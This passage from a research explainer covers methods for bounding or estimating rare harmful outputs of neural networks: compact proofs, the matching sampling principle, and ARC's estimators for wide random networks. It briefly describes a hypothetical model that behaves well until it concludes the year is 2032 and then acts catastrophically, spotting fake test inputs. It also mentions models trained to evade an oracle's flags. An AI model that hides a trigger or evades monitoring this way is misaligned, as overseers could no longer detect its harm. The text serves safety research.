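The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound on accuracy looks close to the true accuracy. But its bound on the error rate, 4.7%, is nearly 60 times the true rate. This gap matters more for safety than for accuracy, because a safety requirement usually concerns a small failure rate.

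The bounds are loose because the explanation is incomplete. The weights contain small, noise-like irregularities that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues could not explain, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the most damaging way. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each shift a score by 0.1 up or down. If the signs are random, the total shift is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. After the softmax, a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 3, while a shift of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. In one of the shorter proofs, a cruder treatment of the unexplained parts reduced the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%. A network with many layers has far more of these parts, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues identify their compounding as a key obstacle.

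Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns competing explanations of the same networks into proofs and compares the results. A more complete explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so the comparison is a useful test of explanations even if the bound is too weak to certify anything.

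People wrote these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper seeks to derive them from a crosscoder, another kind of simplified stand-in, but has not yet produced a formal proof that way. AI systems that write proofs could well remove the bottleneck, but they would not tighten the bounds unless they also found better explanations, because the slack comes from unexplained parts of the network.

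### Why no fast method can work for every network

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect trouble. Take any logical formula with n true-or-false variables, and build a language model that first writes n random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. It then checks whether those bits make the formula true, and writes a harmful token if they do. (A softmax can make this last choice as close to certain as we like.) The probability of harm is

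(number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2ⁿ

Computing it exactly means counting those assignments. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Approximate bounds don't avoid the problem if they must be accurate for small probabilities. With 50 variables, the probability of harm is about 10⁻¹⁵ if exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, and practically zero if none does. A method whose upper bound was always within a factor of ten of the true probability could distinguish these cases, and so decide whether any given formula can be satisfied. That problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it in polynomial time for every formula unless P = NP. Sampling is fast only because it allows an absolute error, such as 0.001, which is far too large to distinguish 10⁻¹⁵ from zero.

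This argument concerns worst-case networks. It doesn't show how hard a typical trained network is to analyse, and practical solvers handle many large formulas easily. But it means that a fast method with tight bounds would have to exploit something special about trained networks, or be given an explanation of the network it is analysing.

### Estimates without samples of the harm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given up on proof and instead aims for good estimates of how likely rare events are. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something catastrophic. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and recognise the test. Researchers who analysed its internals might find that three neurons, each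 detecting a different clue, trigger the bad behaviour if they all fire together, without having to find a text that makes them fire.

ARC's first experiments, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one, two or four layers. The stand-in for harm was a particular token being the most probable next token. Only the input was random, with each of its tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions. Gabriel Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

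Their main method for using the network's internals is a form of activation extrapolation. It records the network's final activations on the sampled inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. A sorting trick avoids checking each pair individually.

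Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high in one sample in 1,000. About 65 samples have a high first part and about 65 have a high second part, so about 4,300 of the artificial samples have both. The estimate is one in a million, which would be right if the parts were independent. But if they were always high together, the true probability would be one in 1,000. This can happen even when the two parts have zero correlation overall.

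In the tests, this method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which drew inputs that favoured the target token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual examples of the rare event. Suppose, for example, that a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Such functions are designed to make it infeasible to find an input with a given output, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of how often each value appears.

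### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since set itself a more general target. The matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* set out in 2025, is a conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as good as sampling from it. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, and a tolerance ε. It should run in about the time of 1/ε² forward passes and satisfy

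(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with the same number of passes. This formulation has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the estimator to answer a family of questions about the network and averaging the error over a random choice of question. A more practical version also requires that finding the explanation take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor.

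The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Informally, it must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a function of n bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried so far, and the only available explanation predicts an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 checked inputs as 1 and keeps the prediction of 0 for the rest. If the function does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that a short explanation for this exists.

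For rare harm, matching sampling is a low standard. If harm has probability 10⁻⁹ and the budget is a million passes, the permitted error is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would meet the standard. Beyond the conjecture, ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

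ARC illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, so the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. Without independence, as with redundant safeguards, the same three probabilities imply only that the catastrophe's probability is at most one in a million, a bound a trillion times larger than the estimate that assumes independence.

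### Wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC proved a version of the principle for one class of networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, whose weights are random because they have not been trained. The goal is to estimate one particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

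Their algorithm carries a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, much as bound propagation carries ranges, without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron's input is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The description consists of cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide random layer, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so these departures are small. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error that shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

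For a network with a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU. At a width of 256, the algorithm needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, it performed worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

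The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities near two in a million, where that many samples would almost always include no such output, the typical error was under 30% of the true value. The algorithm still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

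The theorem limits the error only on average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any one network. If the mean squared error were known to be at most ε², Markov's inequality would imply that at most 5% of random networks have an error above 4.5ε. This would be a confidence bound over random networks rather than random samples. It would not apply after training, because training selects weights for their behaviour and may well produce a network whose error is above 4.5ε.

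Training also undermines the method, because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops most of them. ARC expects to need some form of advice, updated at each training step, about which ones to track. It compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. *ARC progress update* reports substantial progress, but no full solution yet, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

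### Whether an estimate is enough

ARC's argument for estimates starts from the noise that weakens compact proofs. A proof has to add up the worst cases of the 100 unexplained terms, while an estimate can treat the terms as random and let them mostly cancel. Estimates might therefore remain useful in deep networks where any provable bound is close to 1.

ARC also cites the history of mathematics and physics, where people often predict a quantity accurately long before anyone can prove the prediction. When such a prediction fails, someone usually finds a structural reason that a better estimate can take into account. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's director in 2026, argues that neural networks are more complex than other computations but not fundamentally different.

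ARC wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, which could remove a danger that never appeared in any sample. A developer who only wants to know which change makes a model safer can tolerate a lot of error in the estimate. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues successfully trained a small network to imitate another using only their estimates, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

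A sceptic would answer that an unproved estimate is most likely to fail during training. Adjusting the weights until the estimate is low may produce a network for which the estimate is wrong, just as a model trained to avoid an oracle's flags may learn to cause harm that the oracle misses. A sound bound can't fail this way, because lowering it also lowers the limit on the true probability. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an account by one of ARC's researchers, accepts that the estimator must be robust to this kind of training.

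The same account describes the problem of obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This requires access to the whole training process, which an outside evaluator may not have. According to the account, ARC also does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

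ARC also does not require that anyone be able to check an explanation. *ARC progress update* argues that a method needs no such check if its accuracy over the randomness of training has been proven. That is reasonable, but no such proof exists for trained language models. Experiments can test an estimator at probabilities around 10⁻⁵, where sampling can measure the true probability. Success there would be encouraging, but it would not show that an estimate of 10⁻¹² is right, because the structure that causes the rarest failures may never affect more common ones.

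The sceptic's argument is stronger for a requirement such as "at most one harmful response in a million", because an estimate can't establish that the requirement holds. ARC's is stronger for reducing risks that no available method can bound.

Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and the chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the networks at below 50%. Other groups have moved away from seeking the full understanding of networks that such explanations would require. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to the urgent need to monitor and investigate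 current models, so it is only weak evidence that full explanations are out of reach. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
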